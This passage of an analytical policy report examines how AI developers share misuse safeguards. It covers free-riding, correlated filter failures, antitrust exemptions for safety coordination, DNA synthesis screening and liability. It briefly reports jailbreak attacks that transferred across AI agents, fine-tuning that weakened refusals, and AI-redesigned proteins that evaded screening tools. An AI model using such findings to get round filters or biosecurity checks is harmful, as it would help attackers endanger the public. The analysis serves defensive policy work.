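Economists had predicted this shortage of contributors. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that companies that share security information can get the same protection for less money, but that each would rather receive information than share its own. A company that reports a weakness may embarrass itself or help a competitor, while the benefit goes mostly to others, as in the two-ally model of free-riding.

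File-sharing networks provide some of the clearest measurements of how much people contribute to a pool, because researchers could watch what every computer did. In 2000 Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman found that nearly 70% of users of the Gnutella network shared no files, and that the top 1% of sharers supplied nearly half of all responses. BitTorrent, released a year later, gave faster downloads to people who uploaded to others, and its users contributed far more. But rewarding contributions also encourages people to contribute only enough to earn the reward. In 2007 researchers built a version of BitTorrent that uploaded only as much as it needed to and typically downloaded 70% faster.

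In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, group members could contribute money to a common project that paid everyone. Contributions fell towards zero over repeated rounds. When members could pay to fine one another, contributions rose and stayed high, especially in groups that stayed together.

The Forum could require its members to report a set number of weaknesses each year, but they might then report trivial ones. The inspector general had already complained that many of the department's warnings lacked the detail recipients needed to act on them. A better measure would be how many reports led another member to fix something, though someone would have to check that the fixes were made because of the reports.

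Cutting off members that contribute nothing is harder to justify here than on a file-sharing network, because it would leave their models more dangerous. The Forum could instead send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve other benefits, such as access to joint tests or a share of research money, for those that contribute. C would then lose those benefits if it stayed silent, but it would still receive the warnings it could use to protect its users.

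### The same blind spot everywhere

A shared filter spreads good practice quickly, but it also spreads its mistakes to every developer that uses it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made a similar criticism of the terrorism database in 2020, warning that one company's wrong decision could remove lawful speech from many sites at once. For catastrophic misuse, failing to block a dangerous question matters more than blocking a harmless one, because a question the shared filter misses will get through at every developer.

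Whether this makes the public less safe depends on what the attacker has to get past. In the earlier example, three well-protected models had filters that each independently missed 5% of attempts, so an attacker who tried all three had a 14.3% chance of success. If the three companies use one common filter that also misses 5%, the attacker's chance is only 5%, because an attempt that fails on one model fails on all of them. Identical filters on rival models are therefore an advantage, provided they are as good as the filters they replace and no easier for attackers to study.

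Within A's own service, filters work best when they differ from one another, just as A's safeguard and a DNA check work best when they catch different people. The same is true of tests. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, whereas a single shared test will miss it 20% of the time however many developers run it.

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, but also between larger, more accurate models from different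 companies. So A and B could build their filters separately, from the best models they have, and still end up with many of the same weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues studied exam-style questions rather than attacks. A 2025 competition organised by the security company Gray Swan is more relevant. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Most of the attempts involved hidden instructions and leaked data, so the results don't measure how well biology filters resist attacks. But they suggest that A shouldn't multiply its own failure rate by B's, or by an open classifier's, without testing both against the same attacks.

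AI graders can introduce their own blind spot. In another 2025 study, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. If the whole industry uses one model to grade its safety tests, that model may pass others that share its weaknesses. Developers can reduce this danger by exchanging results from different tests and graders, though a single common test would be cheaper and make results easier to compare.

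### What developers asked Washington to allow

Developers may also avoid pools for fear of an antitrust lawsuit. American law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement between developers to build models more slowly could be illegal whatever its purpose, while joint safety research carries much less legal risk if each company still sets its own timetable.

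Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, took comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but had not yet issued them.

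The dispute became prominent on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to Holland & Knight, a footnote mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on the proposal within hours.

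PYMNTS described Amodei's request as a narrow waiver. In October, however, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covers only a few companies and only safety can still permit conduct that antitrust law treats very severely, so people could describe the same waiver as either narrow or broad.

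Congress was already considering an exemption. Latta (2026) offered one in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a nearly identical amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill on July 13, 2026. The Senate text, printed in that day's Congressional Record, would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. It would also let them coordinate to delay or limit the development and release of models, but only after sending the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

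"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so A could lend C engineers to install a filter. If A were sued, the exemption would give it a defence, but A would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that hardly any of the exchange served another purpose. The part on exchanging information would not protect price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts. A court might see a rule that shut non-contributing developers out of a pool as a boycott, which is another reason to send warnings to everyone.

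The companies could coordinate a delay by giving notice, without waiting for permission. Latta's version would require them to notify the FTC too, and would let either agency ask a court to stop an arrangement it thought was in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive. It would also keep the notices secret from the public. C might then not know that A and B had agreed to hold back their models, and outsiders couldn't check whether the danger justified the delay.

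According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the Schiff-Banks proposal to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. But Congress still hadn't passed the bill in late November, when Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that lawmakers hoped to finish it by the end of the year.

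### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a release date

OpenAI said in September that it didn't need a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than a general agreement to slow development, so Lehane and Amodei could both have been right about the law.

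The government's antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption, according to reactions collected by Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Two officials from the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed special treatment.

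Outside critics were harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that coordinated pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. The critics are right that a delay agreed by A and B could protect those two developers' profits, whatever its purpose. But their suspicion is less persuasive against an exchange of warnings, which doesn't stop C from releasing anything or charging less for it.

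AI Central cites an argument that Project Glasswing might itself break antitrust law, because only the consortium's members could use a model far better than anything on the market. Limiting access did give members an advantage, but their head start lasted only about five months, and offering the model to everyone would have made it available to hackers too. The consortium might be fairer if it published its criteria for joining and admitted any defender that met them.

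Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack or ways to block it, was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies left out prices, costs and business plans. An updated statement could cover methods for getting around a model's safeguards, signs of dangerous accounts and the results of joint tests. Congress added a legal exemption for sharing cyber threats in 2015, but three years later only those six outside organisations were contributing to Homeland Security's system. Legal protection may be necessary for some companies, but it clearly isn't enough to get most of them to share.

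Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and thought guidance would help. Several suggested that companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competitors. Miller, an antitrust lawyer who advises companies, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Official guidance can't stop private lawsuits, though courts may take it into account, so a cautious company might still want a law that protects it.

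Two developers, A and B, can exchange a warning about dangerous questions disguised as fiction and then act on it separately. If they agree that neither will release a model before March, they are deciding together what customers can buy. An exchange can also fall between these two cases. If A tells B that a weakness in an unreleased model will take two months to fix, it also reveals something about when it will launch that model. A could avoid this by describing the weakness without naming the model or the timetable.

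An agreement on minimum safeguards is harder to classify. If A, B and C all promised to run a biology filter that stops 95% of a common set of attacks, they would close the gap that informed attackers use. Sharing threat data cannot close that gap while C ignores the data. But the three would also be agreeing on a product feature, and a small competitor might be unable to afford the filter. The agreement would be easier to defend if outsiders set the standard, any company could meet it in its own way, and each remained free to release its model as soon as it passed. Even then, C might refuse to sign, and A and B could lawfully agree to punish it with a boycott only if a court found the boycott reasonable.

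## Can a developer rely on safeguards earlier or later in the supply chain?

Developer A can benefit from a DNA company's checks without an agreement with rival developers, because an attacker may need both A's model and the company's DNA. A software company that builds a product on A's model may similarly hope to benefit from A's filter. Airlines have relied on one another's baggage checks for decades, and economists have worked out when such reliance fails.

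### Bags from another airline

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether companies have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends partly on what others do. Its main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

In December 1988 a bomb in such a bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount in a sequel, also called *Interdependent Security*, that terrorists had checked the bag in at Malta with an airline whose security was minimal. It travelled through Frankfurt to London's Heathrow Airport, and nobody inspected it at either airport because the staff assumed this had been done in Malta.

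The basic model has two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen its bags has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline. Losing a plane costs L. Screening costs c and works perfectly, but only on the airline's own bags. Kunreuther and Heal use unrealistically large numbers to make the arithmetic clear: p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The table gives each airline's expected cost.

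| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | Both: c = 185 | Airline 1: c + qL = 285; Airline 2: pL = 200 |
| Airline 1 doesn't screen | Airline 1: pL = 200; Airline 2: c + qL = 285 | Both: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If Airline 2 screens, Airline 1 should screen as long as c is below pL, which is 200. If Airline 2 doesn't, Airline 1 should screen only if

c < p(1 − q)L

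which is 180. The limit is lower because screening its own bags is useless to Airline 1 if a bomb from Airline 2 would have destroyed the plane anyway. At a cost of 185, each airline will screen if it expects the other to, and neither will if it expects the other not to. They could be stuck paying 280 each when they could both be paying 185. If screening cost 250, neither would screen whatever it expected, although both would still be better off if both did.

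If one company adopts safeguards, that can sometimes tip the rest into adopting them too. In Heal and Kunreuther's example with three airlines, Airlines 1 and 2 can each screen for bombs at a cost of 85. Airline 3 would have to pay 200 and is much more likely to pass on a bomb. When nobody screens, Airlines 1 and 2 each expect to lose 433. Screening would save each of them 100 if no bombs arrived from other airlines, but each faces a 0.1 probability of a bomb from the other and a 0.3 probability of one from Airline 3. Screening is therefore worth only 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63, which is less than it costs, so neither screens. If a regulator makes Airline 3 screen, the value of screening rises to 90 for each of the others, and both screen voluntarily. They gain enough that they could pay for Airline 3's screening themselves. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the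 smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the companies that endanger others most, and that this group is also the cheapest to persuade.

A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the numbers from the table, an airline would pay up to about 181 to screen its own bags when there are ten unprotected airlines, but the owner of one of ten unprotected computers would pay only about 77 to protect it. The figure for computers falls towards zero as the network grows. AI products are like the computers because a weakness in one popular model can reach every product built on it, so the model's developer is a good place to start.

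An airline can also stop relying on others. El Al inspected transferred bags when other airlines did not. A company that builds on A's model can likewise check its users' questions and the model's answers itself.

### What a company gets with A's model

Suppose a company sells an assistant for biology laboratories. It can send its customers' questions to a model on A's servers, or it can run its own copy if A publishes the weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists the safeguards that an imaginary developer puts around a hosted model. The table shows what would happen to each one in the laboratory assistant.

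| Safeguard | A hosts the model | The assistant's maker runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Carries over | Carries over until further training weakens it |
| Classifiers on questions and answers | A runs them | The maker has to supply and run them |
| Identity checks | A checks the maker, but not necessarily its customers | The maker has to check its customers |
| Bans and reports to the police | A can ban the maker, but needs its help to find one customer | The maker has to investigate and ban people |
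| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | A pays for reports and learns from them | The maker has to find weaknesses or follow A's reports |
| Repairs | A updates the service, daily in Clymer and colleagues' example | The maker has to install each repair |

Even the hosted version has a serious gap, because A may see all the assistant's users as one customer. Twenty dangerous questions in a day would look alarming from a personal account, but they are only 0.02% of the traffic if the assistant's users send 100,000 questions a day. OpenAI's 2025 instructions for developers recommended attaching a stable code to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI could detect people who broke its rules without learning their names. This helps only if the assistant's maker makes it hard for a banned user to get a new code.

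The maker may also give the model abilities that A never tested, for example by connecting it to a private library of laboratory methods or to software that splits a customer's question into several smaller ones. With such software, A's classifiers would check each small question but might miss the purpose of the whole. A tested its own service, so the maker can't assume that the results hold for a product that works differently. Clymer and colleagues say explicitly that a developer's safety argument depends on a similar assumption, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones people actually face.

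When a company builds an assistant on its own copy of a model, most of the work of safeguarding it shifts to that company, and some model developers say so. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that some developers would have to add safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. Meta similarly said in its documentation for Llama 3.1 that the model was not designed for use in isolation and needed additional guardrails. A company also can't assume that the weights it downloads came with any protections. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the French developer Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own.

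Companies can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi et al., 2023) reported that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data weakened its refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. That model is obsolete, but a company that adapts a newer one still has to test the adapted version. If A hosts the adapted model, A's classifiers can still catch some of what the model no longer refuses.

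The assistant's maker can reasonably leave much of the filtering to A if every question goes through A's servers with A's classifiers on. The maker still has to know its customers and watch what they do, and A shouldn't assume the maker is doing so unless A has asked for evidence.

### How DNA companies check orders

At the other end of the supply chain, DNA companies look for dangerous orders by checking both the DNA sequence and the protein it would produce, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. Checking the protein matters because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

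Staff have to investigate the matches, so false alarms waste their time. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a study of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin of concern.

*Beyond sequence similarity* treats customer checks as an independent safeguard, but not a substitute for checking the sequence. A genuine university biologist can order something dangerous, and an unfamiliar customer may have an innocent project.

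*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most major nucleic acid suppliers screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones were inconsistent. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a common screening protocol. Its members include big Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national screening policy.

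Gammack, whose company makes DNA, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. This makes the DNA companies' problem worse than that of the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, where screening costs an airline the same whatever its rivals do. Suppose screening costs a DNA company $20,000 a year when every supplier does it, and another $100,000 in lost sales when a rival doesn't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove the larger cost, which helps explain why companies like Gammack's are asking for one.

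Mehta and Hopkins warn that established suppliers may also like a rule that small competitors can't afford to follow. Free tools reduce this danger. According to *Closing the implementation gap*, the non-profit IBBIS gives away software for screening sequences and resources for checking customers. A small supplier still has to pay somebody to investigate the sequences that the software flags.

### The rules in late 2026

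For the federally funded scientists it covers, the US policy of November 5 goes well beyond the industry's voluntary system. These scientists must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that print them only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening software must pass tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also test suppliers with realistic attempts to get past their checks. New printing machines must not print anything that approved software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

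Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover research without federal funding, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens receives none. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market.

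*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other gaps that experts found, first reported by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the many DNA-printing machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University was not sure that NIST would get the money for its new duties.

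Britain and the European Union are further from a binding rule, by Mehta and Hopkins's account.

| Place | Rule | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of federal funding for buyers who break the rules |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None |
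| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue |

Britain's voluntary guidance is fairly demanding as written. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months.

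Mehta and Hopkins think an American rule for the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That is a good argument for the rule, but it wouldn't necessarily stop half of the world's attackers, because an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will order from one of them.

### How often dangerous orders get through

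In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a test of screening software in *Science*. They had used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that the new versions looked different but might still work. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that, in every case, some of the redesigned proteins got past at least one screening tool. After the software makers updated them, the tools flagged 97% of the redesigned versions.

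This was a test of software on computer-generated sequences, and many of the redesigned proteins might not have worked in real life. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that today's design tools may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition without also stopping it from working.

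Wittmann and colleagues then tested four updated tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two tools worked about as well on pieces of around 50 nucleotides as on complete sequences. Another missed more pieces as they got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. The makers of the two weaker tools had newer versions that did better. The scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so a supplier's choice of software matters a good deal.

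These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only sequences that at least three of the four original tools had already caught at full length. The test shows how much detection drops when sequences get shorter, not how often the tools would miss an entirely new threat. Wittmann and colleagues expect such tools to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of its resemblance to known sequences, isn't ready for use.

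A test of the companies themselves went much worse. Researchers invented an organisation with no laboratory and ordered DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus in its name. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium. The test used only one kind of order, and its results predate the new American policy, but it covered every step that has to work, including whether staff look into the customer and stop the order.

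The two results are hard to compare because one measures whether software recognises a sequence and the other measures whether a company sends a parcel. A's managers would put the failure rate of DNA screening at 3% if they used the software result and at 95% if they used the suppliers' result. A developer that switched off its filter because of the lower figure could be underestimating the failure rate by a factor of about thirty.

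In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, an attacker who tried five suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the order, would have a 41% chance of getting it from at least one. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want attackers to remain uncertain about which suppliers are careless. Reporting matters too, because if the first supplier to refuse an order reports it, the FBI may reach the attacker before they have tried all five.

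### When a later check can replace part of A's filter

A's managers might now suggest dropping the biology filter and relying on DNA companies to stop anyone who means harm. To justify that, they would need to show that every dangerous use of the model requires getting past the DNA companies' check, that somebody has measured how often the check fails, and that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as A's filter.

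Even a perfect check on DNA orders would be a poor replacement for A's filter if some attackers could avoid it. Suppose one in ten dangerous projects doesn't need an order from a DNA company, and the company never makes a mistake on the rest. If A's filter lets 5% of attackers through, 0.5% of projects get both the model's help and a way past the DNA company, compared with 10% if A removes the filter. That 10% would probably grow, because attackers would learn to prefer the unguarded route. A's filter also covers chemical weapons, which don't need DNA, so the managers couldn't use DNA screening to justify removing that part of it.

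A's model could help users avoid the check, for example by identifying suppliers that don't screen. That would weaken the safeguard A wants to rely on, so A would have to keep blocking such requests even if it relaxed its rules on ordinary laboratory questions.

Measuring the check's failure rate requires placing realistic orders with real companies and counting how many they ship. NIST's planned tests of suppliers could provide that rate if NIST gets the funding and publishes enough of the results. A could then use a method that Clymer and colleagues propose for a developer's own safeguards. In their example, a hypothetical developer pays testers to get past its safeguards and records how long they take. It then asks experts how long would-be attackers would keep trying, and estimates the risk without the model, with an unprotected model, and with a protected one. A could include the DNA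 check in all three estimates to see how much further its own filter reduces the risk.

The results of testing DNA companies would go out of date. Clymer and colleagues assume, as an example, that the developer can correct a problem within a month of noticing that the risk is rising. Yearly tests would be too infrequent for that.

A's model could make the DNA check less reliable, because the help an attacker gets past A's filter might also improve their chances with the DNA company. The two safeguards could then fail together even if few people have the skill to beat both on their own. As an invented example, suppose testers working without AI get 3% of dangerous orders past the suppliers, while attackers with the unfiltered model's help would get 30% past them. If A relies on the testers' figure and removes its filter, it will expect 3% of attackers to succeed when 30% would. With the filter,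 5% of attackers would get the model's help, and only 1.5% would get both that help and the DNA. People who test DNA companies on A's behalf should therefore have the unfiltered version of the model that A wants to release.

A customer check helps here because redesigning a sequence doesn't give the attacker a real laboratory. It helps less against someone who already works in one, or who uses a convincing forgery that a model helped write. A would need results for the whole process, with both checks in place.

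DNA screening doesn't yet meet these conditions. Private buyers in the United States can legally avoid it, its known failure rates range from 3% to 95%, and no published test of suppliers has used an unfiltered frontier model. Screening is still a valuable addition to A's filter, and A has good reason to support laws that strengthen it. If the conditions were met for one route, A could relax the safeguards that mattered only for that route.

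### Why hacking is different

An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital or a power grid doesn't have to order anything from a company that checks orders for misuse. Bernardi and colleagues describe many defences against attacks on critical infrastructure, such as detecting intruders, sharing information and keeping backup systems. Different organisations run these defences, and an attacker can look for one that runs them badly. If each of 500 hospitals independently has a 1% chance of leaving a serious flaw open, the chance that at least one has done so is over 99%.

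A hacker who gets into one unprotected machine may also gain access to others, which makes Kunreuther and Heal's computer network a better model here than their airlines. An owner who expects others to be careless has less reason to be careful, so A can't assume that everyone will improve their defences just because hacking has become easier.

A could measure how well one power company resists attack, but it couldn't infer much from the result about a neighboring one. Backups and repair plans limit the damage once an attacker is inside. They could justify a lower estimate of the harm from an attack, but if a hospital takes two days to restore its records, patients may die in that time.

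A software patch comes closest to being a later safeguard that A can rely on. Once every user has installed the patch, explaining how to exploit the old flaw does little harm. A could let its model discuss that flaw freely while still refusing to help find new ones. But A would need to know how many hospitals and power stations still run the unpatched version.

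## Who is responsible when several developers could have prevented the harm?

Suppose developer A switches off its biology filter, and an attacker uses A's model to help release a pathogen that kills thousands of people. A's managers reply that developer C's unguarded model would have given the attacker the same help. If they are right, the victims would have died anyway, which makes it hard to explain what A did wrong and may make it hard for their families to win in court.

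### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that somebody else would do the harm anyway, in an essay that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). One example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that nobody should do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Most people don't take this excuse very seriously, because a hired killer could say the same. Glover thinks it is still hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

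Sometimes people who use the excuse really mean that their act makes only a small difference, and Glover thinks the difference often looks small only because it is compared with something much larger. In an earlier example, A's filter lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. That reduction looks minor beside the risk from C, but if an attack would kill a million people, the filter saves an average of 100 lives a year, which people wouldn't normally call pointless.

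A harm can also seem negligible when it is spread across many people. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Later they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover's "principle of divisibility" assigns each bandit a hundredth of the blame for the total harm. The same principle applies to ten developers who each raise the risk by an amount too small to measure.

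When A's act makes no difference to the attack, Glover looks for its side effects. If A drops its filter, B may follow, and A will look hypocritical when it asks lawmakers to regulate C. Glover calls the worst cases spirals, in which each person who gives up makes the next person more likely to give up, as in a run on a currency.

Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the question. The scientist might have no influence on colleagues, a large family to feed and no other job available. The closest equivalent among AI developers is a tiny company that nobody imitates and that would go bankrupt if it kept its filter. A company whose chief executive testifies to legislatures can't plausibly claim to be in that position.

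Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover is wary of people who avoid personal wrongdoing at other people's expense. That worry is weaker here, because A's filter inconveniences some biologists but doesn't make C's model more dangerous.

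### What A and C do together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues instead that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each act by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Under Parfit's test, as set out in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004), an act can be wrong because it belongs to the smallest set of acts without which the victim would have escaped harm.

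Suppose the attack would have failed if both A and C had run good filters, but not if only one of them had. Their two omissions then form the smallest set, and both companies acted wrongly. B isn't responsible, because it had a filter. Under this test, neither A nor C can use the other's carelessness as an excuse.

Petersson doubts that membership of a group makes the act wrong. On Petersson's reading, each shot is wrong because of its own tendency to cause the death. This fits the AI case rather well, since an unguarded model tends to help attackers even if they end up using a different one.

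Parfit later gave up the argument. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and defended the view that consequentialists need to consider only single acts. People have to act on what they have reason to believe, not on what later turns out to be true. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to think he was killing someone, which is enough to make each shot wrong.

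Parfit also argued that people who expect others to behave badly should still try to do better if trying can't make things worse and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. They are excused only if they are certain that the others won't change and if acting alone would be a pointless sacrifice.

A has to weigh the cost of its filter against the chance that the filter prevents an attack. Suppose the filter costs $10 million a year and an attack would do $500 billion of damage, including the value of the lives lost. The filter is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 50,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a capable attacker tries to use A's model and the filter stops them, A should keep the filter unless it is more than 98% sure that this attacker would succeed elsewhere.

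Methodical consequentialists are inclined to think this is the best reply to A's managers, and it doesn't depend on blaming anyone for what a group does. But it leaves a gap, because if A really could be 99.9% sure, the reply would allow A to drop the filter, whereas Parfit's original argument would still imply that A and C together act wrongly.

### Tugs without radios

American courts would probably judge A mainly under negligence law, which requires people to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law, the general law of injuries, to govern most frontier AI development until lawmakers regulate it more heavily.

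A famous tugboat case shows the weakness of one defence developer A might raise, that it took reasonable care because many of its competitors have no better filter. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecast that had led other tugs to take shelter.

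In 1932 a federal appeals court found tugs unseaworthy because they lacked reliable radios, although only one tug company supplied its boats with radios at the time. A reliable set was cheap. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, so C's lack of a filter might help A a little. B's filter would hurt A more, because it shows that a developer can run one and stay in business. In a 1947 case, Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is much the same calculation as the one for A's $10 million filter.

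### Would a filter have prevented the attack?

Even if A was careless, the victims normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without A's carelessness (the "but for" test of causation). This makes the excuse that failed in the tugboat case available again, because A can argue that if it had used a filter, the attacker would have used C instead.

Courts relax the "but for" test in some cases where it would let every wrongdoer escape liability. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither person's carelessness meets the test, but courts generally hold both liable.

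Asbestos cases raised a different problem, because doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. Many workers had breathed in fibres at several workplaces and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, decades later. In 2002 Britain's highest court decided, in *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, that such a worker could win by showing that an employer had wrongly and materially increased the risk. American courts have also let workers sue several manufacturers without identifying whose fibres caused the cancer.

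| How the attacker used the models | Result under the "but for" test | What a court might do |
|---|---|---|
| Got sufficient help from both A and C | Neither A nor C caused the harm | Hold both liable, as with the two fires |
| Used A or C, but nobody can prove which | The victims can't prove their case against either | Perhaps borrow from the asbestos cases |
| Used A, and would otherwise have used C | A's missing filter didn't cause the harm | Unclear |

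The excuse A's managers want to use belongs in the last row. C's model played no part in the attack, so it is unlike the second fire. Courts usually ask what actually happened, and a murderer can't escape conviction by pointing out that another killer was waiting around the corner. But the victims are complaining about a missing filter, so they have to say what a filter would have changed. A would answer that a filter would have changed only which model the attacker used.

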